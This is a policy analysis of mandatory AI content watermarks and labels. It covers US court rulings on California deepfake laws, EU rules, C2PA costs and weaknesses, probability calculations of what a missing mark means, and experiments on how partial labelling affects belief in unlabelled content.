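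Mendez also found the law too vague. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, California couldn't say whether his video broke the law. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that Mendez wrote that the law both censored and compelled speech. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his conclusion that "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content".

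The second law, AB 2655, required online platforms to remove election deepfakes. Mendez blocked it under Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), therefore doesn't settle whether a compulsory label violates free speech. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026.

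The AB 2839 ruling casts serious doubt on laws that require visible labels on political satire, but much less on laws that require hidden marks. California's AI Transparency Act applies regardless of topic and places the duty on the company that provides the generator rather than on the comedian. A hidden mark also doesn't change the video the audience sees, so it doesn't interfere with the joke.

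A company could object that a marking requirement forces it to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment. US courts have generally been more tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, such as the fact that a file came from a company's generator. A text watermark could be a harder case because it influences which words the model writes, even though the pattern has no meaning to a reader.

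The objection could also arise again when a platform reads the hidden mark and tells viewers about it, as California will require of large platforms from January 2027. A satirist's video could then be labeled even though the satirist didn't have to label it. The label would be the platform's speech, so a court would have to consider different rights and perhaps Section 230.

### Art, satire and ordinary editing

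A short label can be accurate and still mislead. If a director uses AI to add birds to one shot of a film, "AI-generated" is a poor description of the film. Under the Commission's guidelines, the marking duty can apply to human work that contains some AI material.

Techdirt raises a similar concern about text. Some people who write in a second language use AI to improve their wording, and some disabled people use it to write at all. A mark that shows only that someone used AI puts them in the same group as people who use it to deceive.

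The EU deals with part of this problem by exempting routine corrections and translations, as well as synthetic voices that only convey a disabled person's own words. Film, animation and game studios also don't have to mark material that stays inside the production process, although they may have to mark the final version.

WITNESS opposes a further exemption for art and satire. A joke that is obvious on a comedian's own channel may not be obvious after someone reposts it in a messaging group, and viewers' age, language and culture affect what they recognise. Exceptions that depend on what is really satire would also be hard to enforce. WITNESS would keep the visible notice unobtrusive and rely on a hidden mark to keep the information with the work when it is shared. For example, a gallery could print the notice on its tickets. If a visitor then posted a video of the artwork, the video would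 lack the notice but might still contain an invisible watermark.

This is a good answer for hidden marks, especially those that describe what the AI did. A C2PA record can show that someone removed an object from a photograph, which is fairer to the photographer than the label "AI". But platforms usually reduce the record to a short label, which loses the detail.

WITNESS saw this problem in the second draft of the EU code, which asked for separate labels for AI-generated and AI-manipulated content but had dropped the system for telling them apart. It suggested using either a neutral icon that viewers could open to see how the content was made, or a set of clear categories with shared definitions. The icon avoids a crude classification, but many viewers would probably never open it.

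### Cost and free software

Engineers who had built C2PA into products told World Privacy Forum that adding it took considerable effort and that it needed long-term maintenance. A large company can spread that work over billions of pictures, but a developer with a few hundred users can't, and may have to follow several different laws. Mercatus Center, an American research centre, counts more than 300 deepfake bills in state legislatures in the 2024 session. Some were narrow, but others imposed broad duties on AI providers, platforms and camera manufacturers.

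ITIF, an American technology policy institute, argues in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) that compulsory labelling is neither reasonable nor effective. It says most AI output is beneficial and harmless, and would prefer policymakers to build trust in all digital content rather than single out AI.

Small developers can avoid much of the cost by sharing tools, as EU law allows. The Commission also says detectors should ideally run on the user's own device. Local detection would save a small company the cost of running a server. It would also remove one of the privacy risks that WITNESS describes, because nobody would need to log which pictures people check.

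A developer of free software, however well funded, could guarantee that every output was marked only by locking the program or withholding its source code, and the program would then no longer be free software. A requirement to supply the program with marking switched on doesn't create this conflict.

For open-weight models, WITNESS wants the original developer to add a mark during training, people who fine-tune the model to preserve it where feasible, and hosting sites to check that the models they distribute keep a mark or get one. WITNESS argues that without such a rule, people who use open models to spread disinformation face "zero friction".

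The proposal would only slightly hinder the disinformation groups WITNESS has in mind, because heavy fine-tuning can erase current marks. It could also require small developers to test whether a mark they didn't create has survived their changes, so "where feasible" would need to be interpreted leniently.

### Do mandates promise too much?

Some critics accept the aims of compulsory marking but doubt that the technology is ready. *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, appeared soon after a White House order promoted watermarks for AI output. It warned that the hype might be hiding problems that had already kept watermarks from being widely used for other purposes, such as tracking content and managing copyright. According to Rubinlake's technology assessment *Digital Provenance*, a later RAND commentary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance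 and Security*, cautions against expecting too much security from provenance systems.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the C2PA specifications for signed metadata fall short. According to Rubinlake's summary of the paper's formal analysis, the current specifications fail to achieve the security goals claimed for them, and relying on them too early could mislead users, platforms and policymakers.

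Testers have also obtained valid signatures on false material, including pictures of credit cards, driving licences and pregnancy tests, according to World Privacy Forum. In another case, a media company announced that it had verified a video using a process that included Content Credentials, but later corrected itself because a social media user had edited in parts of an older, unrelated video. One of the standard's main drafters told World Privacy Forum that most of the forgery tests revealed faults in particular products, possibly built on older versions of the standard, rather than in the standard itself. Either kind of fault can still deceive viewers who trust a forged record.

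Even so, these findings are a weak reason to let AI companies leave marks out, because making a mark optional doesn't make it harder to forge or remove. A vulnerable mark can still identify AI output from people who don't tamper with it.

The more serious risk is that a law could make an immature standard permanent. If every company has to use the same flawed format, nobody has much reason to replace it. The EU reduces this risk by requiring results instead of a particular technique and expecting providers to update their marks as technology improves. Legislators who name one standard in the law, or describe its marks to the public as proof of authenticity, would find RAND's criticism harder to answer.

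### Making only part of the mark compulsory

The most common compromise is a compulsory hidden mark with an optional visible label, as in Google's Gemini. This addresses most of the objections about speech and satire, but viewers must rely on platforms or detectors to find the mark.

The details of marking rules also affect privacy. Chinese services must log who receives a copy without the visible label. This log helps the authorities find people who use such copies to deceive others, but it would also help them find people who use them to mock the government.

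Combining this compromise with redaction would allow different choices for genuine and AI-generated pictures:

| Part of the mark | Genuine photograph | AI-generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden mark as a whole | Photographer can leave it out | Provider must include it |
| Name and account details | Absent unless the photographer adds them | Absent unless the user adds them |
| Exact time and place | Photographer can redact them | Not needed to show that AI made the picture |
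| Visible label | Optional | Optional, except where a deepfake could mislead people |

No jurisdiction has adopted exactly this combination. California's rules for AI generators and new cameras come close, but they require the time and date in every AI mark.

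## What a missing mark tells you when coverage is partial

A missing AI mark is good evidence that a picture is real only if nearly every AI picture reaches viewers with a readable mark. If 30% of pictures are AI-made and 38% of those have a mark, an unmarked picture still has a 21% chance of being AI-made. Even at 90% coverage, viewers may learn almost nothing from a missing mark about whether a picture is meant to deceive them, because people who want to deceive can choose tools that don't mark.

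### Working out coverage

Suppose 1,000 people each make an AI picture and post it on a social media platform. In this invented example, the marks disappear in four steps:

1. 800 people use a generator that adds marks (0.8 of the total).
2. 720 of them leave the marking setting on (0.9 of the 800).
3. 360 of their pictures still have the mark when the platform checks them (0.5 of the 720).
4. The platform shows viewers a label on 216 pictures (0.6 of the 360).

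Coverage is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 22%. A law that made every generator mark its output and removed every marking setting would raise the first two shares to 1. Coverage would rise to only 30%, because the last two steps would lose the same share of marks as before.

Each share must be a share of the pictures that passed the previous step, because multiplying averages from separate tests can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose half of the marked pictures have only a C2PA record and half have only a watermark. If 5% of the records and 95% of the watermarks survive reposting, half of all marks survive. Suppose also that the platform labels 90% of pictures with an intact record but only 10% of those with an intact watermark. In a test batch with equal numbers of each, it would label half. Multiplying the two averages suggests that 25% of marked pictures end up labelled after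 reposting, but the true figure is 7%, because most of the surviving marks are watermarks and the platform labels few pictures that have them.

### From coverage to probability

Let *p* be the share of all pictures that are AI-made and *c* the coverage. Assume for now that no real picture has an AI mark. Unmarked AI pictures then make up *p*(1 − *c*) of the total and real pictures make up 1 − *p*, so

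P(AI given no mark) = *p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*)

For 1,000 pictures, of which 300 are AI-made and 700 are real, the formula gives these results:

| Coverage | Unmarked AI pictures | Unmarked real pictures | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| 22% | 234 | 700 | 25% |
| 38% | 186 | 700 | 21% |
| 90% | 30 | 700 | 4% |
| 99% | 3 | 700 | 0.4% |

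The 38% comes from the 2025 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. It is only an illustration here, because it counts image generators, not pictures.

The first improvements in coverage help so little because a missing mark multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by 1 − *c*. Before anyone looks for a mark, those odds are 300 to 700. Coverage of 38% leaves 62% of them, while raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts the remaining odds by a factor of ten. In this example, coverage would have to reach nearly 98% to bring the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made below 1%.

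The result also depends on how common AI pictures are. If their share doubled to 60% and coverage stayed at 90%, the chance that an unmarked picture was AI-made would rise from 4% to 13%. The relevant share is the one for the kind of picture being viewed, which is different for a friend's holiday snap and a stranger's dramatic picture of a disaster.

Real work sometimes gets an AI mark. *Dream machine* (2026) describes *Tiny Grandma*, a handmade stop-motion animation that YouTube's software labelled as AI-generated in May 2026. Such errors hardly affect what a missing mark means, but they make a mark less reliable. If 1% of real pictures had a false AI mark and coverage was 22%, an unmarked picture would still have about a 25% chance of being AI-generated, and about one marked picture in ten would be real.

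Coverage of text can be low even if a company marks everything. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text, the method on which Anthropic based Claude's watermark. They used two open-weight models, because no public tool could check Claude's own text, and set the detector to a 1% false-alarm rate. It recognised 39% of marked 200-token prose passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones. If 30% of 200-token passages came from a model that marked all its text and people wrote the rest, a passage the detector didn't flag would still have about a 21% chance of being AI-written.

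On computer code, the detector did barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

### When deceivers choose their tools

The formula treats every AI picture as equally likely to have a mark. That is reasonable if marks disappear by accident, but people who want to pass off a fake as real have a reason to avoid them. Suppose that 95% of honest AI pictures reach viewers with a mark, compared with 5% of deceptive ones:

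| Kind of picture | Total | With a mark | Without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Honest AI | 280 | 266 | 14 |
| Deceptive AI | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 267 | 733 |

An unmarked picture has a 2.6% chance (19 in 733) of being deceptive. A viewer who assumed that 95% coverage applied to all AI pictures would expect only one deceptive picture among 715 unmarked ones, or 0.14%, and would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 18.

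In this example, a missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is deceptive. The chance of deception is 2% for a picture chosen at random and 2.6% for an unmarked one. It is only 0.4% for a marked picture, because nearly everyone who leaves the mark in place is honest.

Average coverage in the table is 89%, since 267 of the 300 AI pictures have a mark. Suppose it had been 47% a year earlier, when only half of the honest AI pictures were marked. Coverage would have almost doubled, but the same 19 deceptive pictures would still be unmarked. The chance that an unmarked picture was deceptive would have risen from 2.2% to 2.6%, because fewer honest AI pictures would be unmarked.

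Coverage among deceptive pictures is therefore the figure that matters for deception. It is also the hardest to measure, because researchers can't count fakes that nobody has recognised. The September 2026 study of public posts came closer than most, but its figure of 33% covers only deepfakes that the researchers could recognise.

### Careless and casual misuse

Some people who post fakes take no precautions. A teenager faking a picture of a classmate, for example, may use the most convenient app and post the result without thinking about marks. If half of the 20 deceivers behaved like this and their pictures kept marks as often as honest users' pictures do, coverage among deceivers would rise from 5% to 50%. The chance that an unmarked picture was deceptive would fall from 2.6% to 1.4%, although average coverage would rise only from 89% to 92%.

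This is the best argument for marking by default. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) similarly argues for regulating large companies, even if the rules make detection easy only when nobody tries to evade it.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* adds that removing a mark from one picture may be easy, but removing marks from everything a large operation produces takes work, which may put off some people. This is plausible, although the paper doesn't measure how many people the work would put off.

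The same paper proposes using watermarks instead to estimate how much AI content is in circulation, much as health officials test wastewater to track a disease. If 6.5% of a platform's pictures had a mark and coverage was 22%, about 30% of the pictures would be AI-made (0.065 ÷ 0.22). If coverage was really 38%, the share would be about 17%. The platform would need a separate estimate of coverage, and the count would still miss changes in the use of unmarked tools.

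### Do users move to unmarked tools?

In an April 2023 OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Willison (2024), a software developer's blog. People often don't do what they tell a survey they will do. Of the users surveyed, 69% also expected detection technology to cause false accusations, so some may have been worried about being wrongly accused of cheating rather than about being caught.

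In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all their text, with no opt-out. Within a week, a tool that claimed to remove the watermark got more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked, according to Nemecek and colleagues. A star is only a bookmark, so this shows interest in unmarked text but not how many people used the tool.

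Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that dozens of people had announced cancellations on X. Business Insider spoke to four people who had cancelled. According to Komersant's *Paying users are abandoning Anthropic Claude due to the appearance of “watermarks”*, one moved to the coding tool Cursor and to Grok. Another chose Chinese providers; this person used AI for code review and translation, and feared that clients would find a watermark and impose contractual penalties.

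Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that some users admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to detect AI use in work that was supposed to be human. It warns that the cancellations may be a blip. Anthropic said it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement.

So there is good evidence that a few users will switch services to avoid a mark, but none here that many will. Even a few may be enough to defeat the purpose of marking. In the example above, 20 of the 300 pictures made with AI are deceptive. If everyone who made those 20 left a service that marks its pictures, the company might not notice the loss among its ordinary cancellations.

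### Why companies might not mark

A company that expects to lose users has a reason to wait for its rivals to mark first. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two companies would make these profits, in millions of dollars:

| | Rival marks | Rival doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
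| Company marks | 10 | 6 |
| Company doesn't mark | 12 | 8 |

The company earns $2 million more by not marking, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore leave marks out and earn $8 million each, although each would earn $10 million if both marked. A fine of more than $2 million for not marking would reverse the choice if a regulator could collect it. The fine would not affect an open-weight model that people run at home.

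The comparison doesn't fit every company. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, two years before the EU required it. Besides the commercial reasons the 2025 audit suggested, large companies may want to reduce their liability for harmful content on their platforms. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* expects business customers to be interested in how much their staff use the AI services the business pays for, so these customers may also want marks, though their staff may not.

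*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* suggests that companies may fear that watermarked output will seem less natural than a rival's. Current tests give little support to that fear. Nemecek and colleagues found that SynthID-Text changed prose no more than regenerating an answer with a different random seed did. On code, the share of correct answers fell by about three percentage points on one model and not measurably on the other. Better evidence could perhaps win back users who leave because of poor quality, but those who want to hide their use of AI will object more if the watermark works well.

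### When creators choose whether to disclose

Creators face a similar choice when a platform asks them to label AI content. A creator might earn $100 from an AI video without a label but only $80 with one, because some viewers think less of AI work. If the platform detects and labels half of all undisclosed AI videos, a creator who doesn't disclose earns $90 on average before any penalty. Disclosing then earns more only if being caught costs the creator more than another $20. If the platform detects only one in five, that extra cost has to be more than $80.

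*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) formally models this kind of choice. AI lowers costs more for some creators than for others, viewers value labelled content less, and creators lose further trust if the platform catches them hiding their use of AI. The platform decides whether to require disclosure and how strictly to enforce it.

One study finds that a disclosure rule is the platform's best choice only when AI content is moderately valuable and using it saves a moderate amount. The rule mainly discourages people from using AI when its quality is low, and suppresses good AI content when its quality is high. As AI improves, the platform's best policy therefore moves from strict deterrence to catching only some violations, and finally to dropping enforcement.

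"Best" here means best for the platform, which earns a share of creators' revenue. The model predicts that the platform will stop enforcing labels when AI videos are very good, which may be when viewers most need them to tell whether a video of a riot, for example, is real. The model is about labels that creators add, so it doesn't settle whether AI companies should embed hidden marks. But it gives a reason not to rely on platforms' own policies in the long run.

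### Marking real pictures instead

Since deceivers won't mark their fakes, a natural alternative is to mark real pictures. The calculation then works in the opposite direction. Let *a* be the share of real pictures that reach viewers with a valid signature from a camera or phone, and assume that nobody can forge one:

P(AI given no signature) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

If 30% of pictures are AI-made and half of the real ones are signed, an unsigned picture has a 46% chance of being AI-made. If 90% of the real ones are signed, the chance is 81%, and at 99% it is 98%.

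At present, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture is AI-made. In July 2026, IPTC found a C2PA record on 0.22% of news pictures. If the same share of real pictures were signed, a missing signature would raise the chance that a picture was AI-made from 30% to 30.05%.

A signature that is present can still be valuable when few people sign. This is the main advantage of marking real pictures, because one photographer can benefit without waiting for everyone else. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) gives the conditions for a reliable "human-made" label. If buyers pay a premium *π* for the label, it costs honest makers *c*ₕ, and it costs sellers of AI work *c*ₐ to obtain it falsely, then only honest makers will use it when

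*c*ₕ < *π* < *c*ₐ

For example, a label that adds $5 to a picture's price distinguishes honest photographers from forgers if honest photographers can get it for $1 and forgers would have to spend $20. If forging the label costs $2, both groups will use it. The fault in Nikon's Z6III lowered the cost of forgery to almost nothing until Nikon revoked its certificates.

The paper predicts that the premium will rise as AI content becomes more common. That would encourage more of the honest photographers to sign, but also make forgery more attractive. If the premium rose to $25, a forger could spend $20 on a forgery and still profit, so the label would need stronger protection as it became more valuable.

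*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) argues for marking authentic content on the device that captures it and criticises C2PA for leaving viewers to decide which signers to trust. A watermark from the camera could survive when a platform strips the signed record, but a photographer in danger would also find it harder to remove.

### Why silence doesn't give deceivers away

In theory, honest people might sign their content without a law requiring it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how voluntary disclosure can "unravel" until nearly everyone discloses.

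Suppose five people are selling photographs that would fetch $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 if buyers knew how heavily each had been edited. A signed record would reveal this. If nobody signs, buyers can't tell the photographs apart and offer the average price, $60. The argument then proceeds step by step:

1. The owners of the $80 and $100 photographs sign, because they can get more than $60.
2. Buyers realise that the best photographs have gone, so they offer $40 for an unsigned one, the average of the remaining three.
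3. The owner of the $60 photograph now signs.
4. The average of the last two is $30, so the owner of the $40 photograph signs as well.
5. Only the $20 photograph is unsigned, and everyone knows what that means.

If this worked for news pictures, viewers could treat every missing signature as an admission. But the argument relies on several conditions:

- Signing costs little or nothing.
- Owners can stay silent but can't make false statements.
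- Buyers know that the owner could have signed.
- Buyers can see whether there is a signature and draw the right conclusion if there isn't.
- Owners care only about how buyers will value the photograph.

A modest cost is enough to stop the process. If signing costs $15, the owners of the three best photographs still sign. The owner of the $40 photograph doesn't, because signing would leave them with $25, less than the $30 that buyers offer for an unsigned photograph. Two photographs stay unsigned, and buyers can't tell which is worth more.

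The third condition fails because adoption is low. Most photographers use a device that can't sign, and platforms discard many existing signatures, so a viewer can't assume a signature is missing by choice. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* similarly argues that a missing C2PA record would be suspicious only if people applied the standard to all content and websites preserved and interpreted the records.

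People can also disclose selectively. In a trial for *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which tested a system for crediting AI use in social media posts, one creator selected "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images. The paper found no proof of deliberate deception, but it warns that someone could admit to removing a small object from a picture while hiding that AI had generated all of it. The partial disclosure might make viewers trust the picture more. Honest creators may disclose nothing because they expect viewers to judge them for using AI.

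The last condition fails for people who have private reasons not to sign their pictures. A witness to a crime by soldiers may leave out the signature because it could help the soldiers find the witness. Suppose 90% of all real pictures are signed, but only 10% of those from witnesses in a dangerous country, and 30% of the pictures from that country are AI-made. A viewer who used the 90% figure would give an unsigned picture from there an 81% chance of being fake, when the correct figure is 32%. This is the same mistake as assuming that deceivers mark their pictures as often as everyone else, but here it leads the viewer to distrust real evidence.

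Unravelling would not persuade deceivers to mark AI pictures either. The photographers in the example sign because buyers will pay more. But an AI mark usually makes a picture less convincing, so someone who wants people to believe a fake gains nothing by marking it.

### Forged and misleading marks

The calculations for signed pictures assumed that nobody could forge a signature. But a false record can carry a valid signature, as the Nikon fault showed. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that legitimate companies can also sign misleading records.

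Someone who obtains a watermark's key could mark genuine content as AI-made. Companies can keep the key secret by running the detector themselves, but outsiders then have to trust their results.

A genuine watermark can mislead too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Claude's mark may appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. If a refugee wrote her own testimony and had Claude translate it, a detector could flag the translation. The watermark would correctly show that Claude had processed the text, but an opponent could present it as proof that Claude had made up the story.

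If a file has two marks, a forger has to deal with both. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests that a conflict between a watermark and a signed record gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help people who want to deny real evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake.

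*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court. A commander recorded giving an unlawful order could claim somebody had cloned the voice. A government shown footage of guards mistreating detainees could claim AI had generated it. Such a claim can be useful even if the judges eventually reject it, for instance because the prosecution has to spend time and money answering it.

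A missing AI mark is weak evidence against a claim that a video is fake, because a competent forger would have left the mark out. Suppose judges initially think there is a 30% chance that a video is fake, and 5% of deliberate forgeries have an AI mark. Finding no mark should lower their estimate only to 29%.

A camera signature is much better evidence. If half of genuine videos are signed and forgers get a valid signature for 1% of fakes, a signature should reduce the judges' suspicion from 30% to less than 1%.

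The same scheme would give the commander a new argument against unsigned videos. With those figures, a missing signature would raise the suspicion from 30% to 46%. The commander's lawyers could point out that half of all genuine videos are signed and ask why this one isn't. The prosecution's best reply would be to ask how many people in the witness's position could have signed safely. If hardly any could, the judges' suspicion should stay at about 30%.

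## How people judge unlabelled content when some content is labelled

In most experiments, people find unlabelled content slightly more believable when nearby content is labelled. The best evidence concerns fact-checkers' warnings. The effect is smaller with AI labels and may apply mainly to genuine photographs rather than to unlabelled AI pictures. Labels can also make people doubt true stories that have AI illustrations.

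### Warnings on some false headlines

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested whether putting warnings on some false headlines makes people trust headlines without warnings more. In 2017 they showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines.

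The researchers converted participants' accuracy ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The warning lowered the ratings of false headlines that carried it by 0.032 and raised the ratings of headlines without a warning by 0.011, whether they were true or false. Both effects were small but unlikely to be due to chance. Participants' willingness to share the headlines barely changed, perhaps because they had just answered a question about accuracy.

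A second experiment, in 2019, asked only about sharing. It involved 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online. The researchers stamped "FALSE" in red on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and for a third group they also stamped "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones. The table shows how often participants said they would consider sharing each kind of headline:

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
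|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

With "FALSE" stamps only, a false headline that escaped the stamp did better than it would have done if nobody had stamped anything.

### When extra trust is reasonable

Some extra trust in unlabelled content is justified. Pennycook and colleagues modelled a person who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. This person starts with an estimate of how likely a headline is to be true, and makes assumptions about how often fact-checkers check headlines and how often they make mistakes. In the model, seeing no warning always raises the estimate.

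In the second experiment, 16 of the 32 headlines were true. After the researchers stamped 12 of the false ones, 16 of the remaining 20 were true. Someone who knew these numbers should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unstamped headline was true from 50% to 80%.

Many participants also misunderstood what a missing stamp meant. The researchers had explained that an unstamped headline might be true or unchecked, yet 38.3% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps said afterwards that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines.

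The four false headlines without a stamp seemed more credible because of the 16 true ones around them. These four were chosen at random in the experiment, but someone spreading a fake online can leave it unlabelled on purpose.

### Labels on some of the AI pictures

In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, an early guide to designing AI labels, First Draft asked whether the labels would create an "implied un-manipulated effect". Several experiments have since tested for this effect, with mixed results.

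Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan report one of the most direct tests in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 mock posts, mostly about politics. Six contained genuine photographs and six contained pictures made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. Two other groups saw a label on three randomly chosen AI pictures. The label read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other, with a sentence explaining that the post contained AI media. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

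On a scale from 0 to 1, either label lowered the rating of an AI picture by about 0.09, or just over a quarter of a standard deviation. Unlabelled pictures gained 0.019 on average, or 0.057 standard deviations. Genuine photographs gained 0.024, while unlabelled AI pictures gained 0.011, which was too little to rule out chance. Only the gain for AI pictures measures false assurance, since more trust in genuine photographs is a benefit of labelling. The study was too small to show whether the difference between these two gains was real.

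The participants were also more cautious than the labels warranted. Three of the six AI pictures were labelled, so six of the nine unlabelled pictures were genuine. Someone who knew this should have raised their estimate that an unlabelled picture was genuine from 50% to 67%. Participants didn't know these numbers, but the small shift in their own estimates suggests that few of them took a missing label as proof that a picture was genuine.

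Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that seeing labels on earlier pictures had almost no overall effect on whether people thought a human had made later, unlabelled AI pictures of political subjects. The researchers explain this as two effects cancelling out, with the labels making unlabelled pictures seem more authentic but also making people more sceptical. This explanation is plausible but less secure than the overall result, because researchers can randomly choose who sees a label but not who becomes sceptical.

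*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with a total of 11,044 participants, in which people who saw labels on only some of the AI content in political news posts rated unlabelled content as more authentic.

### Mistaking a real picture for a true story

The absence of a label can mislead people even when every AI picture is labelled. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 mock social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each post paired a human-made or AI-generated picture with a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. A third group saw posts in which one in three AI pictures had no label and one in three human-made pictures had a false one.

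The researchers compared the people who saw labels, accurate or not, with those who saw none:

| Picture | Claim | Effect of labels in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | People believed the claim less |
| AI-generated | True | People believed the claim less |
| Human-made | False | People believed the claim more |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

People seem to have used the label as a clue to whether the claim was true, even though both true and false stories can appear with real photographs or AI illustrations.

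To measure how well participants could tell true claims from false ones, the researchers calculated

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of true claims that a participant believed, *F* is the share of false claims that they believed, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A score of zero means that the participant did no better than guessing. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse at the task. The difference only just passed the usual test for statistical significance.

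In discussion groups the same team held before this survey, many of the 18 participants expected to lose confidence in labels if they saw mistakes. But the survey participants kept relying on the labels even when a third were wrong. They may not have noticed the errors, since realistic AI pictures are hard to recognise.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Sanderson and colleagues asked who had made the picture, Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event had happened, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked whether the claim was true. A label may change the answer to one of these questions but not the others. For example, Sanderson and colleagues found that people thought labelled pictures were less likely to be human-made but no less likely to be truthful.

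The type of unlabelled picture probably matters too. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect for unlabelled AI pictures, which is compatible with the small, uncertain rise in the German study. An experiment that combines AI pictures with genuine photographs is more likely to find a rise, and one with 11,044 participants can detect a much smaller rise than one with 877.

Fact-checkers' warnings probably have a stronger effect than AI labels on how people judge unlabelled content, because a "FALSE" stamp implies that somebody is checking the posts, and people may assume that an unstamped post has passed. An AI label gives them less reason to assume this.

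AI labels may also remind people that fakes exist. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people read Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Being told that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. People who see labels on part of a feed learn that it is a mix, which could make them warier of everything in it. This would fit the scepticism that Sanderson and colleagues describe.

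### How many fakes need a label

If unlabelled fakes do gain credibility, labelling too few of them could do more harm than good. Let *q* be the share of fakes with a label, *d* the fall in belief when a fake has one, and *s* the rise when it doesn't. Labelling lowers average belief in fakes only if

*qd* > (1 − *q*)*s*, which means that *q* > *s* / (*d* + *s*)

The experiments imply these thresholds:

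| Experiment | Fall with a label (*d*) | Rise without one (*s*) | Share that needs a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, accuracy | 0.032 | 0.011 | 26% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, sharing false headlines | 13.7 points | 6.4 points | 32% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, all unlabelled pictures | 0.091 | 0.019 | 17% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, unlabelled AI pictures only | 0.091 | 0.011 | 11% |

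Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at about a third, close to their sharing result. For AI labels, the 11% figure is the most relevant but the least certain, because the true rise may be zero.

In the September 2026 study of public posts, 33% of recognisable deepfakes had a label, which is above all four thresholds. But careful deceivers may avoid labels far more often. If only 5% of their pictures had a label, the German figures imply that labelling would raise average belief in those pictures by about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This harm is very small, and labels would still help people recognise other people's AI pictures.

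The formula assumes that *s* stays the same however many fakes have labels, but *s* may be smaller if people know that most content is unchecked.

According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook took more than three days to add a warning after fact-checkers had disputed a story, so the story could spread unlabelled in the meantime. AI marks have an advantage over fact-checking here, because a platform can read a mark as soon as someone uploads the file.

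### What a label does to the content that has it

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested several labels on misleading AI pictures with 7,579 Americans. Every label lowered belief. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post.

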